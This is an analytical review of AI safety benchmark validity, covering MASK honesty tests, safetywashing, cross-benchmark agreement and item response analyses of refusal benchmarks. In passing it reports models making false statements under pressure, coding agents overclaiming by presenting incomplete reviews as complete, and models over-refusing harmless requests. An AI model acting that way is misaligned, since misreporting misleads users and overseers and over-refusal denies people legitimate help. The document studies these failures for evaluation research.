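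Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. The larger, newer models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than real prompts from software developers. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". Smith and colleagues admit that asking about realism may itself make a model more likely to judge a prompt unrealistic.

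This also weakens the check with GPT-4o. An actor would admit after the play that the lines were false, so a model's admission doesn't show whether it was lying or acting. A chatbot deployed as a salesperson is also playing a role, but its false statements mislead customers whatever is going on inside it. MASK is reasonable evidence about that risk, but poor evidence that a model intended to deceive, which is what Smith and colleagues want to detect.

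They also warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained that it was Qwen under most questioning. So when a model contradicts itself between two contexts, its belief may have changed. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation for MASK. When prompts explicitly requested false content, three models rated their own deceptive answers as very unlikely to be true, with average belief between 0.05 and 0.115 on MASK and two other datasets. But MASK's own prompts are less direct, so the result may not carry over fully.

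Experiments on a single model are more encouraging. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. These methods raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Differences in size or training budget can't explain the gain, because the model was the same throughout. Some of the gain could still come from evasive answers, since the starting score is close to Llama 3.3 70B's score when evasion counts as honest.

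There is little evidence from other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game and reports no significant relationship. With 12 models, only a correlation above about 0.58 would have been significant. Winning also requires skill at deceiving people, which an honest model might have but not use.

MASK is still in use and still separates some models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which leaves out cases where the model's knowledge was unclear, gives scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for Code World Model, a coding model. But MASK covers only outright false statements. Liar's Bench, a 2025 collection for testing lie detectors, also includes strategic omissions and irrelevant truths, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

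*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a newer test that doesn't require finding out what a model believes. It gives coding agents files to review. An agent overclaims if its final report contradicts evidence in its own context, for example by presenting an incomplete review as complete. Agents from different providers and at different levels of capability overclaimed. The task is ordinary office work, so role-play is a less likely explanation. But a false report could be an honest mistake. As *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out, a record of what an agent did doesn't necessarily reveal what it judged to be true when it reported.

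### Should safety research avoid what scale improves?

In their forum post, adamk and colleagues repeat the advice in *Safetywashing* to concentrate on problems that scaling won't solve, and would leave the rest to capabilities researchers. They add that if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, there may be little computing power set aside for safety, and using it to make models smarter would be a waste.

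They don't regard a high correlation as bad in itself. Ideally, they write, researchers would find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. *The Sweet Lesson*, another forum post, similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should improve with computing power. One of its examples is debate, in which longer arguments between AI assistants should give people more confidence in the result. If such a method worked, safety scores would start to correlate with capability because safety research had succeeded. Somebody still has to do that research, so a high correlation is a poor reason to have neglected the problem beforehand.

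*Safetywashing* itself lists arguments for continuing to work on properties that correlate with capability, though it calls them dubious. One is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do, so good average behaviour is not enough. Another is that people will need some way to supervise systems more capable than themselves, whatever the current benchmarks show. The paper replies that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, today's alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good reason to distrust the benchmarks, but not to abandon the problem they were meant to measure.

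A correlation also doesn't measure the slope, or how much a score rises with capability. In the comments, nostalgebraist argued that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if that slope is large. If scores rise only from 90.0% to 90.4% across a wide range of models, the correlation can be perfect, but developers will have little improvement to advertise. adamk, who was not speaking for the other authors, largely agreed and added that a targeted safety method would usually stand out clearly on such a benchmark.

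For people who use the models, the failure rate matters most. Suppose three successive models, each more capable than the last, obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. Safety improves with each gain in capability, but an agent running the third model and reading 1,000 such pages a day would still obey the instructions in 50 of them. Its users would remain at risk even if the next model did better. The forum post applies its advice only to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, though the same benchmark is often used for both purposes. A high correlation with capability may be a good reason to stop using a benchmark's score as proof of progress in safety research, but a poor score is still a good reason not to release a model.

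## Whether benchmarks for the same construct agree

If two benchmarks measure the same safety property, they should roughly agree about which models have it. Li and colleagues compared four agent benchmarks, but these covered three different risks, so the comparison couldn't test this well. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that capability benchmarks mostly agree, even when they are meant to measure different constructs, but many safety benchmarks for the same construct disagree.

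### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The design comes from Campbell and Fiske, who pointed out that every test combines a construct with a method of measuring it. Two tests can correlate because they share a construct or because they share a method, so researchers need at least two of each to tell which. If they measure every construct by every method, the correlations form a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

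Here is an invented matrix for refusal and bias. Each construct has a multiple-choice test and a free-text test that another model scores. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Refusal, judged | Bias, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (.90) | | | |
| Bias, multiple choice | .50 | (.88) | | |
| Refusal, judged | .60 | .20 | (.92) | |
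| Bias, judged | .15 | .55 | .45 | (.85) |

The two refusal tests correlate at .60 and the two bias tests at .55, although their methods differ. Campbell and Fiske require these correlations to be clearly above zero. They also require them to be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method (.20 and .15) and between tests that share only a method (.50 and .45). The invented tests meet all three requirements. A fourth, that the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can be checked only with at least three constructs.

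The matrix also contains a method effect. Refusal and bias correlate at about .18 when the formats differ and at about .48 when they match, so a shared format adds about .30 to the correlation.

Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at .63 to .78. The ratings of each trait correlated at only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske thought that a shared method typically mattered more than a shared trait in research on individual differences.

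*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to language models by giving them two personality questionnaires. It counted a trait as distinct if the questionnaires' correlation on that trait exceeded the relevant correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. This was a fairly easy test of convergence because both methods were questionnaires.

Nobody has built a benchmark for every construct in every format, so AI benchmarks don't fit the matrix neatly. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped existing benchmarks by construct. They calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks and compared the average within each group with the averages between groups. If the benchmarks measure what their makers claim, the averages within groups should be higher.

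### Which benchmarks they compared

They took most of their candidates from *SafetyPrompts* and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). For each benchmark, they copied the phrase its makers used for what it measures, then grouped similar phrases, using HELM's categories where they existed. They left out benchmarks that need human raters, several turns of conversation or a non-Latin script.

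They dropped four benchmarks as saturated because the best model's score was above the median model's by less than 5% of the score range. They dropped another four that ranked three models differently than HELM did, apparently because of output formats. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. The prompt asked for one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka argue in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that hidden implementation choices like this account for much of the variability in model rankings.

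The lists in the appendix give these groups for the 48 benchmarks that remained:

| Construct | Benchmarks | Pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | 28 | GSM8K, law school admission questions |
| Knowledge | 5 | 10 | MMLU, TruthfulQA |
| Comprehension | 2 | 1 | Questions about stories |
| Summarization | 2 | 1 | Summaries of news articles |
| Refusal | 10 | 45 | HarmBench |
| Bias | 8 | 28 | BBQ |
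| Over-refusal | 3 | 3 | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
| Safety detection | 3 | 3 | Recognising toxic comments |
| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | 3 | WMDP, a sycophancy test |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | ETHICS |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | Revealing people's email addresses |

Excluding eight of the original 56 benchmarks leaves 17 capability and 31 safety benchmarks. The paper gives the original split as 17 and 39, but six of the eight excluded benchmarks appear to test capability, so the original split was probably 23 and 33. The count also treats different scores from one dataset as separate benchmarks.

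The team could check 14 benchmarks against HELM, 13 for capability and one for safety (Civil Comments), and removed the four whose rankings looked unreliable. This uneven screening matters for the main result because some of the unchecked safety benchmarks may have similar formatting problems, which would lower their agreement with one another.

### Agreement within and between constructs

The average correlation between benchmarks for the same construct is 0.29 higher for capability constructs than for safety constructs. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations vary widely from pair to pair, and many are near or below zero. The evidence is much better for refusal and bias than for safety detection, which has only three pairs of benchmarks.

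Among capability benchmarks, leaving out summarization, the average correlation between benchmarks for the same construct is no higher than the average between benchmarks for different constructs (the difference is 0.00). A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the capability benchmarks have convergent but not discriminant validity, so agreement among reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

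The prompts may partly explain this. Desai and colleagues told models to give only a letter or a final answer on most of the reasoning tests, to make scoring easier. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a model solved about four times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps. When models don't write out their steps, a reasoning test may depend more on recall, which would make it more like a knowledge test. This can't be the whole explanation, since the GSM8K prompt allowed a few short steps and some of the 53 models reason before they answer.

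Poor construction is only one possible cause of low agreement between safety benchmarks. The "unsafe behaviour" group combines hazardous knowledge, sycophancy and a set of questions about risks from advanced AI, and there is little reason to expect models to rank similarly on all three. The bias group includes a test of whether models treat groups of people differently when they should, for example when the law does so. According to the appendix, the prompt for this test included an instruction to ignore protected characteristics entirely. A model that followed this instruction would do badly on part of the test, whatever its biases.

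Desai and colleagues don't take low agreement between benchmarks as evidence that one is badly made, because a construct can have many sides. Their example is the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate. Two refusal benchmarks, one about self-harm and the other about cybercrime, could likewise both be sound and still rank models differently. If they did, neither could support a general claim that one model is better than another at refusing harmful requests.

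The grouping affects the results in another way. TruthfulQA counts as a knowledge test here, following HELM, but Ren and colleagues counted it as a safety benchmark in 2024 and found that it tracked capability closely. Counting it as a safety benchmark here would probably strengthen the link between safety and capability, even though the models' answers would be the same.

### Predicting individual answers

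Two benchmarks can rank models alike even when their scores depend on different abilities. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks whose items are scored right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and used item response theory to predict them in two ways. One gave each model a single trait value for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate value for each benchmark.

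They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, separate values should barely raise the AUC.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
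| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability construct, overall | 0.012 |
| Ethics and any capability construct | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability construct | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety construct, overall | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Overall, the gain is nearly three times as large within safety constructs as within capability constructs, which supports the main finding. But the gain for refusal, 0.021, is closer to the gain for reasoning than to the safety average, so other safety constructs must raise that average. The refusal benchmarks may have more in common than their rankings suggest.

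The published confidence interval for the 0.032 is narrow, from 0.0319 to 0.0326. It comes from resampling the items, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change with different models or benchmarks. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, and Desai and colleagues doubt that all of them do.

The two analyses disagree for some pairs. CALM, a bias test, has a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test about matching database records, which might suggest that CALM measures reasoning. But using separate traits improves the prediction for that pair by 0.063, about five times the average for capability benchmarks. Neither result establishes what CALM measures, and Desai and colleagues don't treat either as decisive.

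### Which safety constructs follow capability, and in which direction

Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than among themselves. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them may measure capability, as Ren and colleagues had argued. In a related measure in the appendix, the average correlation of these four constructs with capability, ignoring signs, is only 0.04 higher than their average correlation with other safety constructs. Desai and colleagues give no confidence interval for this difference. A difference this small is consistent with some of these benchmarks measuring capability, but it is weak evidence that they generally do.

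Higher scores are better on all of these tests, and scores correlate positively with capability for ethics but negatively for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One privacy test involves asking for a named person's email address, and a model that has memorised more of its training data can presumably reveal more addresses. Similarly, a model that answers more questions about weapons correctly gets a worse safety score on WMDP.

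Of these benchmarks, only those that correlate positively with general capability are open to safetywashing. The directions of the correlations match the 2024 results for ETHICS, WMDP and sycophancy, and many of the models are newer. This is a partial replication, since the two studies share some benchmarks.

The negative correlation for WMDP may also become less stable as developers train models to refuse hazardous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge and declines to share it.

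Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are the clearest case of benchmarks for two safety constructs giving different results. Their average correlation is −0.42, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, and they appear to do so.

It is less clear that the two kinds of benchmark measure different traits. A general readiness to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. The large gain of 0.062 in the item-level analysis doesn't rule out such a shared trait, because that analysis doesn't allow a single trait to raise one score and lower another. The team reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to get around this problem but doesn't mention doing so for over-refusal. Either way, evaluators need both scores to catch a model that refuses everything.

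### When the format matters more than the construct

Desai and colleagues also looked for method effects in two smaller sets of benchmarks. The first contained bias benchmarks with separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a real construct, a model's gender score on BBQ should agree more with its gender score on DecodingTrust than with its race score on BBQ. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation for the same group across benchmarks was at most 0.28.

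A model that is biased about gender may well be biased about race too, so high agreement within a benchmark isn't suspicious in itself. The low agreement between these benchmarks is the problem, because a gender bias score from one of them is a poor predictor of the score from another.

The second set contained benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The team analysed it with a partial Mantel test, a regression in which each observation is a pair of benchmarks. The test estimates how strongly a shared construct and a shared format each predict the pair's correlation, and it assesses significance by shuffling the benchmarks. With formats divided into multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a model as judge, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct. When the team used only two format categories, judged benchmarks and all others, the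 format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct coefficient fell to −0.058, so a shared construct no longer predicted higher agreement.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because format and construct overlap almost completely in this set. According to the appendix, a model judges nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. Of the 190 possible pairs, only 35 share a format but not a construct, or a construct but not a format. Sixteen of these match a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, two constructs that hardly differ. The other 19 all involve one benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench.

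SG-Bench, a safety benchmark with several kinds of task, has a multiple-choice part that ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-text refusal tests. This could be a method effect, but picking the safer of two options is also a different task from refusing a harmful request. As with ETHICS and sycophancy, the multiple-choice task may measure whether a model can identify the right behavior, while the free-text task measures how it behaves.

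Replacing Qwen3-30B with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge made almost no difference to the result for format on the four benchmarks for which the team had scores from both. So a quirk of one judge doesn't explain the result, although the two judges could share biases, and the team couldn't swap the judges that came with other benchmarks. A better test would put the same harmful requests to the same models in several formats and score each format in more than one way. That would be much closer to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind.

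### Two bias tests that may measure something else

Among the bias benchmarks in the study, BBQ is the one developers report most often. They reported its accuracy score for three of the 11 major model releases that Desai and colleagues list from April 2025 to March 2026. It was the only bias test reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", because the passage gives no information about their strength. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly.

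Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy fits better with reasoning than with bias. They calculated its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis of HELM's results had also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests.

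This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy shouldn't be used alone to measure bias, but it doesn't show that BBQ is a reasoning test. The other bias benchmarks barely agree with one another, so almost any reliable test that depends partly on capability might look more similar to reasoning benchmarks than to bias benchmarks. The accuracy score also averages BBQ's ambiguous questions with its disambiguated ones, whose answers are stated in the passage. Among Ren and colleagues' chat models, only the disambiguated questions correlated positively with capability, so the link with reasoning may come mainly from them.

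In DecodingTrust's fairness test, by contrast, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age, education and other details. The score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, regardless of accuracy, so a model that always answers "no" gets a perfect score. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of the men and 10% of the women, the difference is 20 percentage points.

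This test's correlation with knowledge is negative, and it is 0.14 stronger than the test's correlation with bias. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real income inequality reproduce it in their predictions. If so, the test measures whether models use that knowledge where the test's makers consider it unfair to do so. Some people would call that bias and others would call it accuracy, so the disagreement is partly about the construct. The same method keeps some benchmarks under their original construct. For example, OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, fits its own construct better than any of the three capability constructs they tried, by at least 0.52.

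### How analysis choices change agreement

Researchers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it correlates with an established one. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analyzed results from dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models. They found that whether two benchmarks appear to agree depends heavily on choices that researchers seldom justify.

How closely benchmarks agree depends on which benchmarks are compared and which models are included. AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although people use all three to judge the general quality of a model's answers. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. Agreement was also lower among models of similar rank than among models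 picked at random, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

These figures are Kendall correlations, which equal the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose two tests rank four models identically except that the top two swap places. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so the Kendall correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while the Spearman correlation is 0.8. If "high agreement" required 0.7, the tests would meet it by Spearman but not by Kendall. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar gap of about 0.2 between Kendall correlations and Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, and noted that some researchers apply the same threshold to both.

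The BenchBench software carries out a recommended procedure for testing whether a new benchmark agrees with established ones. The procedure compares the new benchmark with an average of several established ones, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reports the agreement among closely ranked models separately. It judges the new benchmark's correlation against those of other benchmarks instead of a fixed threshold. Together, these changes reduced the standard deviation of the results across repeated analyses from 0.31 to 0.10.

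Their threshold is generous. A benchmark passes unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below the average, so about 84% of benchmarks will pass if the correlations are normally distributed. The threshold also tests only for convergence. Perlitz and colleagues warn that strong models are strong at many tasks, so two benchmarks can agree closely without measuring the same quality. The results for reasoning and knowledge are an example.

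Low agreement is also ambiguous, because an unreliable benchmark can't agree consistently with any other benchmark. Desai and colleagues checked for saturation but did not estimate each benchmark's reliability, so they can't say how much of the disagreement among safety benchmarks is noise. Running the same benchmarks several times would help estimate that noise and take much less work than building new ones.

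In other respects their study follows the advice fairly well. It covers many models and compares each benchmark with groups of others. Its main conclusions rest on differences between correlations calculated in the same way, so they don't depend on an arbitrary threshold. But it reports agreement only across models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Capability benchmarks would probably agree less across the few leading models that a developer or customer might be choosing between.

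Desai and colleagues also didn't remove general capability from the scores before comparing them, but they suggest doing so in future work. That would show whether reasoning benchmarks share anything that knowledge benchmarks lack. It could also change how well safety benchmarks appear to agree, since some pairs may disagree only because one benchmark's scores rise with capability and the other's fall.

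No independent team appears to have repeated the study yet. The closest to a replication is the team's own comparison of 27 models released before October 2024 with 26 released since. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones, so the result isn't due to weak, outdated models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) also examined whether benchmarks rank models consistently, but it used only 11 models from four families and covered only capability benchmarks.

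Some safety benchmarks still agree when researchers control for general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm, which tests how agents respond to harmful requests, and resistance to jailbreaks, after controlling for two knowledge tests. The confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two safety benchmarks overlap in what they measure. The result therefore shows that safety benchmarks can agree, but gives little evidence of how strongly they usually do.

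## Whether a single trait stands behind a score

A benchmark score adds up a model's answers to many items, often hundreds. If all the items depend mainly on one trait, such as a readiness to refuse harmful requests, the total is a fair summary of that trait. If they depend on several, two models can get the same total for different reasons. On Borsboom and colleagues' view of validity, the first question is whether such a trait exists, because a test can't measure something that doesn't exist.

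Nobody can observe the trait directly, but it should leave a pattern in the answers. Psychologists have statistical methods for finding such patterns, and researchers have applied them to safety and capability benchmarks.

### How item response models work

The simplest item response model gives each language model one number, *θ*, for its latent trait, and each item one number, *b*, for its difficulty. The probability that the language model passes the item is

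*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. A language model whose trait equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. This is the one-parameter model, because a single number describes each item. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for how sharply the item separates language models with more of the trait from those with less:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

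Suppose a cautious model has a trait of 1, a lax model has a trait of −1, and a harmful request has a difficulty of 0. If the item's discrimination is 1, the cautious model refuses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, and the lax one with probability 0.27. If the discrimination is 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so a single answer better distinguishes the two models. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses, for example 0.2 on a question with five options.

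Software estimates all these numbers together from a table of passes and failures. It will produce a trait value for every language model even if the items have nothing in common, so the value is no evidence that a trait exists. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, assuming one trait for each. The trait values ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. This agreement is useful for shortening the benchmarks, which was their aim, but it would probably occur whether a benchmark measured one trait or several. To test for a single trait, researchers have to compare the one-trait model with models that allow more.

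### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for common traits behind whole benchmarks. It treats a model's score on benchmark *i* as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

score*ᵢ* = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ

The weights are called loadings. If two benchmarks share only one factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the actual correlation is 0.30, one factor isn't enough. Ren and colleagues computed their capabilities score with principal component analysis, which differs from this model mainly in having no separate error term for what is specific to each benchmark.

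Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, combined the two methods. They ran 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark. They then factor-analysed the trait values for the 134 chat models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

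| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model |
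| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm | String matching |

There is good evidence that refusal strictness is a single trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for not refusing too much. Desai and colleagues had earlier found the same trade-off with fewer models. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with the truthfulness factor (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

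The other two factors are much less secure, because each depends on a single pair of benchmarks. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC at 0.58. The factors' names don't fit very well either. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, and the study lists AdvBench as a refusal test too.

The second and third factors could instead be method effects, meaning that they reflect how responses were scored rather than what the benchmarks test. As the last column of the table shows, language models graded all four benchmarks on the first factor, smaller trained scoring models graded both on the second, and string matching graded both on the third. The factors match the type of scorer at least as well as they match what the benchmarks test. The trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard makes a method effect less likely for refusal strictness. Rescoring all the saved responses with the same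 few judges would help show whether the scoring method produced these factors.

The number of factors is also uncertain. Two of the criteria that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used favour three factors, and another favours two. They also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual answers. A criterion that penalises complexity (BIC) favoured two traits, while predictions of unseen AI models' answers kept improving up to four, though each added trait helped much less than the one before. They conclude that there are at least two factors and treat the third as additional structure. This reading is sensible and is enough to rule out a single safety trait behind these eight benchmarks.

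The study included no capability benchmarks, so it didn't directly test how either factor relates to general capability. But truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at only 0.01, which limits how strongly both can correlate with capability. If two factors are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third quantity can't add up to more than 1. If truthfulness correlated at 0.8 with capability, for example, refusal strictness could correlate with it at no more than 0.6. General capability therefore can't account for most of both factors, though it could account for most of either one. *Safetywashing* found a close link between TruthfulQA and capability, but this doesn't settle which factor that might be, because it used the multiple-choice version and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used written answers.

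The results make a plain average of the eight benchmarks hard to interpret. A model that starts refusing more requests of every kind gains on several benchmarks and loses on only one, so its average can rise while it becomes less useful. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average more statistically coherent. In the composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, it raises the mean correlation between benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. But the reversed composite measures strictness and gives a model a higher score for refusing harmless requests, which is not what people usually mean by safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

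### The search for "harmful refusal"

Even a single benchmark may not measure just one trait. In their October 2026 audit, Stewart and colleagues looked for a single trait in HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five datasets into an overall score. They chose "harmful refusal", the tendency to decline dangerous or prohibited requests, because developers train models to do this and it could plausibly be one trait.

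Four of the five datasets might measure a single trait. Three of them are saturated, since the 81 models in the audit passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyze individual items.

Spagliardi and colleagues also study Anthropic Red Team, one of the three saturated datasets, and argue that trait values still separate models at the top. On this dataset, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their trait values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This range is partly an effect of the trait scale. On 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and one failure, a difference already visible in the raw scores. The trait scale stretches that difference without adding much information. An item's information about a model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is about 25 times smaller when the model has a 99% chance of passing than when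 it has an even chance. The trait values are therefore least precise for the safest models, so a saturated dataset can still pick out the weaker models but is a poor way to rank the best ones.

For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues first tested how many traits they needed to predict the answers. They hid 20% of the answers, fitted various item response models to the rest, and measured the log-loss on the hidden answers. Log-loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the log-loss back to a typical probability.

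| Item response model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One-parameter | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, any item on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by type of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 in the first row makes the single trait look worse than it is. The one-parameter model is the two-parameter model with all discriminations equal, so it can't fit the data better than the best two-parameter solution. The published fit statistics imply that it did fit better, and therefore that the software missed the best solution. The one-parameter model also predicts far better, so the fair comparison is between its 0.322 and the three-trait model's 0.258. That gap is smaller, but the three-trait model predicted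 better on all five random splits of the data.

The three types of request are standard (a direct harmful request), contextual (a request within a longer scenario) and copyright (a request to reproduce protected text). The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it. A model that has not memorised the text can therefore pass a copyright item without being inclined to refuse.

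When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The one-trait model was again the two-parameter model, so a better one might have narrowed the gap further. They say this result doesn't establish two distinct constructs. Without the copyright items, HarmBench may be close to measuring one trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated HarmBench as measuring a single trait, but they used 296 items, about the number that remain without the copyright ones, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

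### When the developer makes a difference

The second test checks for differential item functioning. If an item measures only the tendency to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass it, regardless of who built them. The test therefore compares models from different developers that are equally strict overall, to see whether they still differ on a particular item.

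Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by their estimated trait and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models inside each band. Suppose that 8 of 10 models from one developer pass an item in some band, and 5 of 10 from another developer do. The odds of passing are 8 to 2 and 5 to 5, so the odds ratio is 4. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*)

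In each band, *A* and *B* are the first developer's passes and failures, *C* and *D* are the second's, and *N* is the total. A ratio of 1 means no difference. To set a threshold for flagging items, the team simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer effect and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of those items.

The method flagged 13 of HarmBench's 398 items, and a second method, which used exact trait values instead of bands, flagged 17. When the team matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests, the totals fell to 1 and 2. Many of the apparent developer effects may therefore have come from measuring different kinds of request on one scale. For example, two models with the same overall value could differ on every copyright item because one developer handles copyright more strictly.

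Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the drop doesn't prove this. If a developer's models are unusually strict about copyright, a copyright trait estimated from the same items will absorb that difference and hide it. A few flags also remained after matching by type of harm, mainly for cybercrime (2 and 4).

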